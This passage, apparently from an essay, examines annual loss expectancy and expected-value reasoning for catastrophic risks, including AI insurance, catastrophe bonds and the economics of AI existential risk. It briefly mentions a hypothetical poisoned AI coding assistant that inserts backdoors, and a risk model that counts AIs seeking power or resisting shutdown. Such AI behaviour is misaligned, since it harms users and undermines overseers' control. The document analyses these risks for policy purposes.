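Adding independent arguments for safety gives more assurance than calculating a smaller probability from a single argument. The 2008 safety analysis of black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider made three arguments: such black holes should evaporate, stable ones should keep an electric charge that would make them harmless, and any dangerous ones would already have destroyed certain stars. If each argument independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would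 be 1 in a billion. By contrast, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes one of the physicists behind that analysis as speaking of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. At that level, the chance of an error in the argument matters far more than the calculated probability.

### The dismal theorem

Economists had faced a similar problem with climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that expected losses could become arbitrarily large just because nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

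The argument measures a disaster by how far it cuts consumption, meaning everything people have to live on. It assumes that an extra dollar is worth more to the poor than to the rich. At a degree of risk aversion Weitzman thought plausible, an extra dollar becomes worth four times as much to someone whose consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much to someone whose consumption falls by 99%.

Suppose that future growth follows a bell curve. If economists know how wide the curve is, extreme falls in consumption are so improbable that the expected value of an extra dollar is finite. But they have to estimate the width from limited observations and allow for the chance that the curve is wider than their estimate. This fattens the tails. The probability of a deeper fall now shrinks more slowly than the value of a dollar rises, so their product grows without limit. More observations thin the tails,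 but no finite number of them makes the expected value finite. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost anything today to have one more certain dollar in the future.

Unlike the infinite Pareto mean, the average loss of consumption here remains finite, because nobody can lose more than everything they have. But the value of a dollar to people grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero.

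Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He made the answer finite by setting a floor under consumption, which he derived from what a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If that price is a hundred times yearly consumption per head, the floor is about 1% of today's level, and if it is a thousand times, about 0.1%. A dollar is worth a hundred times more at the lower floor than at the higher one. The answer therefore depends heavily on a price for the end of civilisation, which is as hard to justify as Posner's.

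The Yale economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he pointed out that, without a floor, Weitzman's way of valuing consumption implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10 to the power of a million. He also showed that fat tails alone do not make the expected value of a dollar infinite. In a simplified version of the model, it stays finite unless the degree of risk aversion is at least one more than the tail exponent.

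Nordhaus estimated that exponent from falls in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimate was around 4.2 for falls of more than about 15%. Even with an exponent of 3, the theorem would require a risk aversion of 4, twice the value Weitzman used. For falls of more than 70%, the estimate dropped to about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, and the most extreme cases all came from Liberia.

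This is good evidence about national disasters but weaker evidence about global ones. Liberia could trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it. The theorem is about a collapse that includes every country, and no country in the sample went through one.

Nordhaus and Weitzman disagreed less than the argument suggests. Nordhaus concluded that tail events are sometimes extremely important, though he had found no case in which the expected loss does not converge to a finite value. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to the theorem's particular form.

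Nordhaus also proposed a practical test, which is to recalculate the answer with rarer events included. For example, a building code that ignores earthquakes rarer than once in a hundred years might keep houses 100 metres from a fault. If the distance stays near 100 metres when rarer earthquakes are included, those earthquakes hardly matter. If it rises to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the answer depends on the cut-off. The breach model with an exponent of 0.7 fails this test because its mean doubles each time the limit rises tenfold.

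### The case for expected value

Defenders of expected value can reply that real losses are always bounded, so an infinite mean comes from the model, and that a large expected loss is a reason to spend more on safety, not to stop calculating. Both points are right, and they answer much of the criticism. Short records, a badly estimated tail exponent and a flaw in a safety argument all produce a wrong average, but they don't show that a correct one would be useless, and Ord and colleagues' correction is itself a weighted average.

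A decision may not need an exact figure. Suppose the rate of the $1 billion disaster could be anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 a year. Its ALE lies between $100,000 and $10 million, and a safeguard that halves the risk reduces the expected loss by between $50,000 and $5 million a year. Whatever the true rate within that range, the company should buy the safeguard at $40,000 a year and refuse it at $6 million. It needs a better estimate only if the price is between $50,000 and $5 million a year.

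The possibility of ruin is a stronger objection. Most people would be right to refuse the risky fund, even though its probability is known and its average is calculated correctly. Expected money is therefore the wrong rule for anyone who cannot recover from the loss. This doesn't refute expected utility, which lets the owner give ruin as much weight as they think it deserves. But for extinction, someone still has to choose that weight, which cannot be derived from expected value.

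Critics also worry that if tiny probabilities of enormous losses count, anyone can block any project by imagining a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". Ord and colleagues replied that when no plausible mechanism connects an act to a disaster, as with dropping a pencil, not acting is just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the objection does not apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

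A large expected loss does not show which precautions are worth paying for. Nordhaus noted that if no policy can stop the worst asteroids, their cost should not affect the choice between policies. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, thought that moving people away from most coasts would cost more per year than the tsunami losses it would prevent.

The choice is harder still when a society faces several catastrophes at once. *Averting Catastrophes* (2014), by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, shows that a society facing five catastrophes may do best to avert only three, and not necessarily the three with the highest ratios of benefit to cost. Each catastrophe is large enough to change how much the society has left to spend and to lose, so the value of averting one depends on what happens to the others. An ALE table lists a separate value for each loss,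 which is reasonable for broken compressors and lost tapes but can rank catastrophes in the wrong order.

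## Putting an annual loss figure on AI

A lender that replaces its credit analysts with an AI system exchanges one set of losses for another. It should lose less to tired or inconsistent staff. But it may face discrimination claims if the system is biased, and bad loans if the economy changes while the system goes on applying old patterns, a problem known as model drift. Huwyler (2025), in *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend*, uses ALE to compare the two sets. The firm estimates the ALE of each scenario with and without the AI system and adds up the differences:

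Risk delta = Σ (ALE_current − ALE_AI)

A positive total means the system lowers the firm's expected losses, which counts as a benefit of buying it. A negative total is a running cost.

Suppose staff errors cost the lender $2 million a year and the system would cut that to $800,000. Drift would add $400,000 a year, and a $5 million discrimination suit every ten years would add another $500,000 a year. The risk delta is then $300,000 in the system's favour. If a suit comes every five years instead, it is $200,000 against. The lender's decision therefore depends on how often suits come, which is the figure it knows least about, because it has long records of staff errors but none of lawsuits over a system it has not yet switched on.

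Huwyler concedes that it is hard to assign probabilities to unprecedented threats, and calls for industry benchmarks for the ALE of AI risks. In the meantime, Huwyler recommends that firms reserve 10% to 15% of their AI operating budget for losses the estimates miss. Huwyler defends the method as the National Bureau of Standards did in the 1970s, by arguing that a stated guess is better than a hidden one.

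AI losses are easier to estimate than fire losses in one respect, because a firm can run the system thousands of times before any customer uses it. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) splits the expected loss per use into three factors that a firm can investigate separately: the probability that the system fails, the probability that a failure gets past the firm's controls and does harm, and the average cost of that harm. If a chatbot handles a million refund requests a year and fails on one in a thousand, the firm's controls catch 95% of the failures, and each one that gets through costs $80, the ALE is $4,000. Because these losses are small and frequent, the firm will know within weeks if the figure is wrong.

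Srivastava applies the calculation only to harms with a natural unit, such as dollars or hours of outage, and does not convert lost privacy or dignity into money to complete the total. The three factors also leave out harm from a system that works as designed, such as when a fraudster uses it successfully.

### Insurance without a claims history

Insurers need an expected loss before they can set a premium. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calculates it as severity × probability × usage. It then adjusts the result for the system's design, the sector and the chance of many claims at once, and divides by one minus the profit margin to get the premium. If the adjustments raise the chatbot's $4,000 by half, to $6,000, and the insurer wants a 20% margin, the premium is $7,500.

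Few insurers have the claims data to fill in this formula, and public incident databases rarely record what an incident cost. Trout and colleagues suggest substitutes. An insurer can estimate severity by looking at what similar human mistakes cost and by hiring testers to find out how much damage an attacker could make the system do. It can estimate probability by simulating ordinary use and counting the failures. It can estimate usage by measuring traffic to the AI model, which is a better guide than the customer's revenue. Trout and colleagues expect claims tables to go out of date quickly even once they exist, because the length of task that AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months.

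Trout and colleagues' index of incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, but incidents per year rose about fourfold. Because annual loss expectancy (ALE) counts losses per year, it also quadrupled if the average cost of an incident stayed the same. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

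The average cost has probably changed. In 2022 a typical case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 families were suing over deaths, and a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false AI search results that it blamed for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues see this as a sign that extreme losses are becoming more likely, and warn that each new policy could eventually add more catastrophe exposure than its premium covers.

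They still think cover of billions of dollars per company is achievable by 2030. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents and so has an interest in that conclusion.

### One fault, thousands of claims

Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business AI systems, according to Trout and colleagues, so one fault could affect thousands of policyholders. In August 2026, Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), published a hypothetical example in which an insurer has 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $2 million limit. The average premium is $15,000, so the insurer collects $150 million a year. About 2% of customers have an ordinary incident each year, at an average cost of $250,000, so the expected annual loss is $50 million. The insurer can check that figure against its own records.

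Now suppose that 4,000 of the customers write software with the same AI coding assistant, and someone poisons its model so that the code it suggests contains a hidden way in for attackers. If the attackers use it against all 4,000 at once, the insurer could owe 4,000 times $2 million, or $8 billion, which is equal to 53 years of premiums.

At a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year, full payouts would add $8 million to the insurer's ALE, and at 1 in 100 they would add $80 million, more than all the ordinary claims combined. Gen Re argues that neither figure has any basis, because no such event appears in any insurer's records.

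Gen Re explains the difference between risk and uncertainty with two urns, an example borrowed from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 20 marbles, of which one is amber, so a bet that pays $100 for drawing amber is worth $5. The other urn is made of frosted glass and also holds 20 marbles, each amber or blue. Nobody can see how many are amber, so the same bet could be worth anything from nothing to $100. The economist Frank Knight called the first situation risk and the second uncertainty. In Gen Re's view, an insurer can price only the first.

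People do set prices under uncertainty. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, in which investors put up money, collect a high yearly payment and lose their stake if a defined disaster happens. It calls the true probability "highly uncertain" but assumes an expected loss of 2% a year. Investors would want several times that on top, so AI developers would pay 10% to 14% of the sum covered each year. If five developers paid $10 million each, they could buy between $350 million and $500 million of cover. If the assumed loss were 0.5% and investors wanted the same multiple of it, the same $50 million would buy between $1.4 billion and $2 billion. Nobody has the records to show that 2% is a better assumption than 0.5%.

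Gen Re proposes changing the contract. If each policy pays at most $100,000 for losses from a shared software supplier, the coding-assistant attack can cost the insurer no more than 4,000 times $100,000, or $400 million. This calculation requires only the number of affected customers and the policy limit. To count those customers, the insurer has to know who uses which supplier, but even if every customer were hit, it would pay at most $1 billion.

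The cap limits what the insurer pays but doesn't reduce the damage. If each of the 4,000 customers who use the coding assistant lost $2 million, the total loss would be $8 billion. The insurer would pay $400 million and the customers would bear the other $7.6 billion.

### Which AI risks are insurable

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and applied six traditional tests of insurability to a selection of the threats. These are some of their verdicts:

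| AI risk | Random | Probability and cost assessable | Independent losses | Limited maximum loss | Affordable premium | Not deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False output ("hallucination") | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model drift | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Staff using unapproved AI | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
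| Failure of a widely shared model | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |

The passes are less certain than they look. Leung and colleagues relied on insurers' public descriptions rather than signed policies, and found no published claims figures for any of the AI products. Seven of the products cover model drift, yet a companion paper found no drift incidents among 3,054 recorded AI incidents. Insurers' willingness to quote a price is evidence that they think they can assess the risk, but it doesn't show that their assessments are accurate.

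Leung and colleagues are more optimistic than Gen Re about estimating the probability for shared models. They think an insurer can partly estimate it from the suppliers' records of past failures. Those records may help with outages, but they contain little about a poisoned model. Even if the insurer knew that the $8 billion attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, which would make the ALE only $800 per policy, it would still need access to $8 billion in case the attack happened. If investors charged 5% a year to keep that sum available, the insurer would pay $400 million a year, well over twice its total premium income.

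### Catastrophes without a precedent

For larger disasters, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from a standard insurance model called the compound Poisson process. Catastrophes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and each has a cost Z drawn from the same probability distribution. The total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far. The expected loss in a year is λ times the average of Z, which is the ALE again. The model also gives the spread around that average: the variance of a year's loss is λ times the average of Z². A $1 billion disaster once in ten years and a $100 billion disaster once in a thousand years both have an ALE of $100 million, but the standard deviation is about $316 million a year for the first and $3.2 billion for the second.

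The model requires the distribution of Z, which nobody has for AI catastrophes. Carpenter and colleagues think analysts cannot even list the possible events, let alone assign them probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues also assume that the average loss is finite, which may be false for heavy-tailed losses.

They propose imagining the missing events. One team writes a detailed story of a disaster, such as an AI-assisted chemical attack on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters estimates its probability and cost. The organisers publish the results, add them to the estimated total and commission another story. Keeping the two groups apart should make the underwriters less likely to overestimate a disaster's probability because its story is vivid.

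Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who looks only at past events will underestimate the expected annual loss. If underwriters give an imagined disaster a 1 in 500 chance each year and a cost of $50 billion, leaving it out lowers the estimate by $100 million a year. But the proof assumes the underwriters' figures are correct on average, which is the point in dispute. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for a disaster that has not happened cannot be checked against reality. A detailed story is also less likely than the general kind of disaster it represents, so the underwriters have to know which one they are estimating.

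In a Delphi study, a structured survey of expert opinion, 272 AI specialists judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practice continued. A 10% chance spread evenly over five years is about 2.1% a year. A catastrophe could mean $100 billion in financial losses, which gives an ALE of $2.1 billion, or a million deaths, which at $10 million a life gives $210 billion. It could also mean civilisation-scale intangible harm, which has no agreed price. Even a perfect forecast that one of these would happen would leave the annual loss uncertain by a factor of at least 100.

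A 2026 calculation of the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 looks much more precise. It gives 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. It covers six threats, such as an AI system that seeks power or resists being switched off. For each threat, it multiplies a starting probability by the chance that every safeguard fails, then adds the six results. The inputs are ranges from expert opinion, and a computer drew values from them at random 1,000 times.

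The interval is narrow largely because the computer drew each input independently, so one expert's high figure tends to cancel another's low one. But if the experts are all too optimistic or all too pessimistic, their errors add up. Moving just the six starting probabilities together to the bottom of their ranges lowers the answer to 8.2%, and moving them to the top raises it to 17.9%, both far outside the interval. More random draws would not fix this, because they reduce only sampling error.

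Ross Anderson's first objection, that rates for rare disasters are guesswork, therefore fully applies. His second, that consultants fit the figures to a budget, does not obviously apply, because there is no client budget to fit and the ranges are open to inspection. The result could not be used in an ALE anyway, because its severity scores run from 1 to 10 and are not in dollars.

### The case for a price on existential risk

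The economist Charles Jones makes the strongest case for valuing such a risk in money. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that US policymakers already place on a life when they decide what to spend on safety. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year.

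This is an ALE of $5,000 for each person ($10 million times 0.05% a year). It counts only people now alive. In Jones's fuller economic model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even with no value placed on future generations. Jones also compares the figure with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

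Even if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the simple calculation still supports spending 0.5% of GDP, or about $150 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. AI Frontiers puts current spending by the leading AI developers on safety research and compliance at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

The estimate is more sensitive to two other assumptions. The $10 million figure has the same weakness as Posner's $7 million, since it comes from choices about much smaller risks. More importantly, the sum is the value of removing the whole risk. If $150 billion of spending removed only a hundredth of a 0.1% risk, that reduction would be worth $1.5 billion. Jones makes the result depend on how effective the spending is, but there is little evidence on that.

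*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a higher figure, spending of at least 10% of consumption every year even if the probability of doom is around 1%. It compares a future with risky AI to one in which this spending guarantees a good outcome, which no known safety programme does.

### Who bears the loss

A social estimate like Jones's does not measure what an AI company would pay to protect itself. A company worth $100 billion might have a system with a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm. The ALE would be $10 billion for society but only $100 million for the company, because bankruptcy limits the company's loss to what it is worth.

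Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk at a cost of $1 billion a year. It would save society an expected $5 billion a year and the company $50 million. The company would lose money by buying it, even though society would gain overall. Both calculations are correct and use the same probability.

Insurance cannot close most of this gap. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI disasters above about $50 billion, which is 0.5% of the harm in this example. They suggest arrangements like the one for American nuclear power, where insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, and the government backstops the rest. Such a scheme would give AI companies a reason to monitor each other's safety, but taxpayers would still bear nearly all of a $10 trillion loss.

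The size of the loss also depends on which effects the estimate includes. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars in lost output over five years if insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped using AI.

### Deciding without an annual figure

Insurers and regulators already have ways to prepare for disasters whose probability they do not know, such as stress scenarios. Under its terrorism insurance programme, the US government has asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday. Carpenter and colleagues point out that insurers have to estimate their losses but not the probability of the attack. An insurer can therefore find out whether it could pay the claims even if it does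 not know how often terrorists attack Atlanta. But someone chose that scenario over countless others, and an insurer needs at least a rough idea of how likely it is to decide whether to hold extra capital against it.

An insurer can cap its losses by contract without estimating how likely they are, but it needs that estimate to price the $400 million it still covers. The customer also needs an estimate to decide whether the capped policy is worth buying.

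Laws and company policies use harm thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, set its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. With a threshold, lawmakers and companies don't need to say how much worse one catastrophe is than another, but someone still has to judge how likely the harm is. The California law applies to a "foreseeable and material risk", and a company has to decide whether its model makes severe harm likely enough to hold back a release.

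In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose making that judgment explicit. In one arrangement they describe, developers estimate the probability and harm of each scenario, independent experts check the work, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They found that nuclear power, aviation and three other industries combine such estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. A guarantee would remove the need for a probability only if engineers could prove that it holds. Touzet and colleagues doubt that engineers can do this for today's AI, because developers train these systems on data instead of designing each part, and cannot fully explain how they work.
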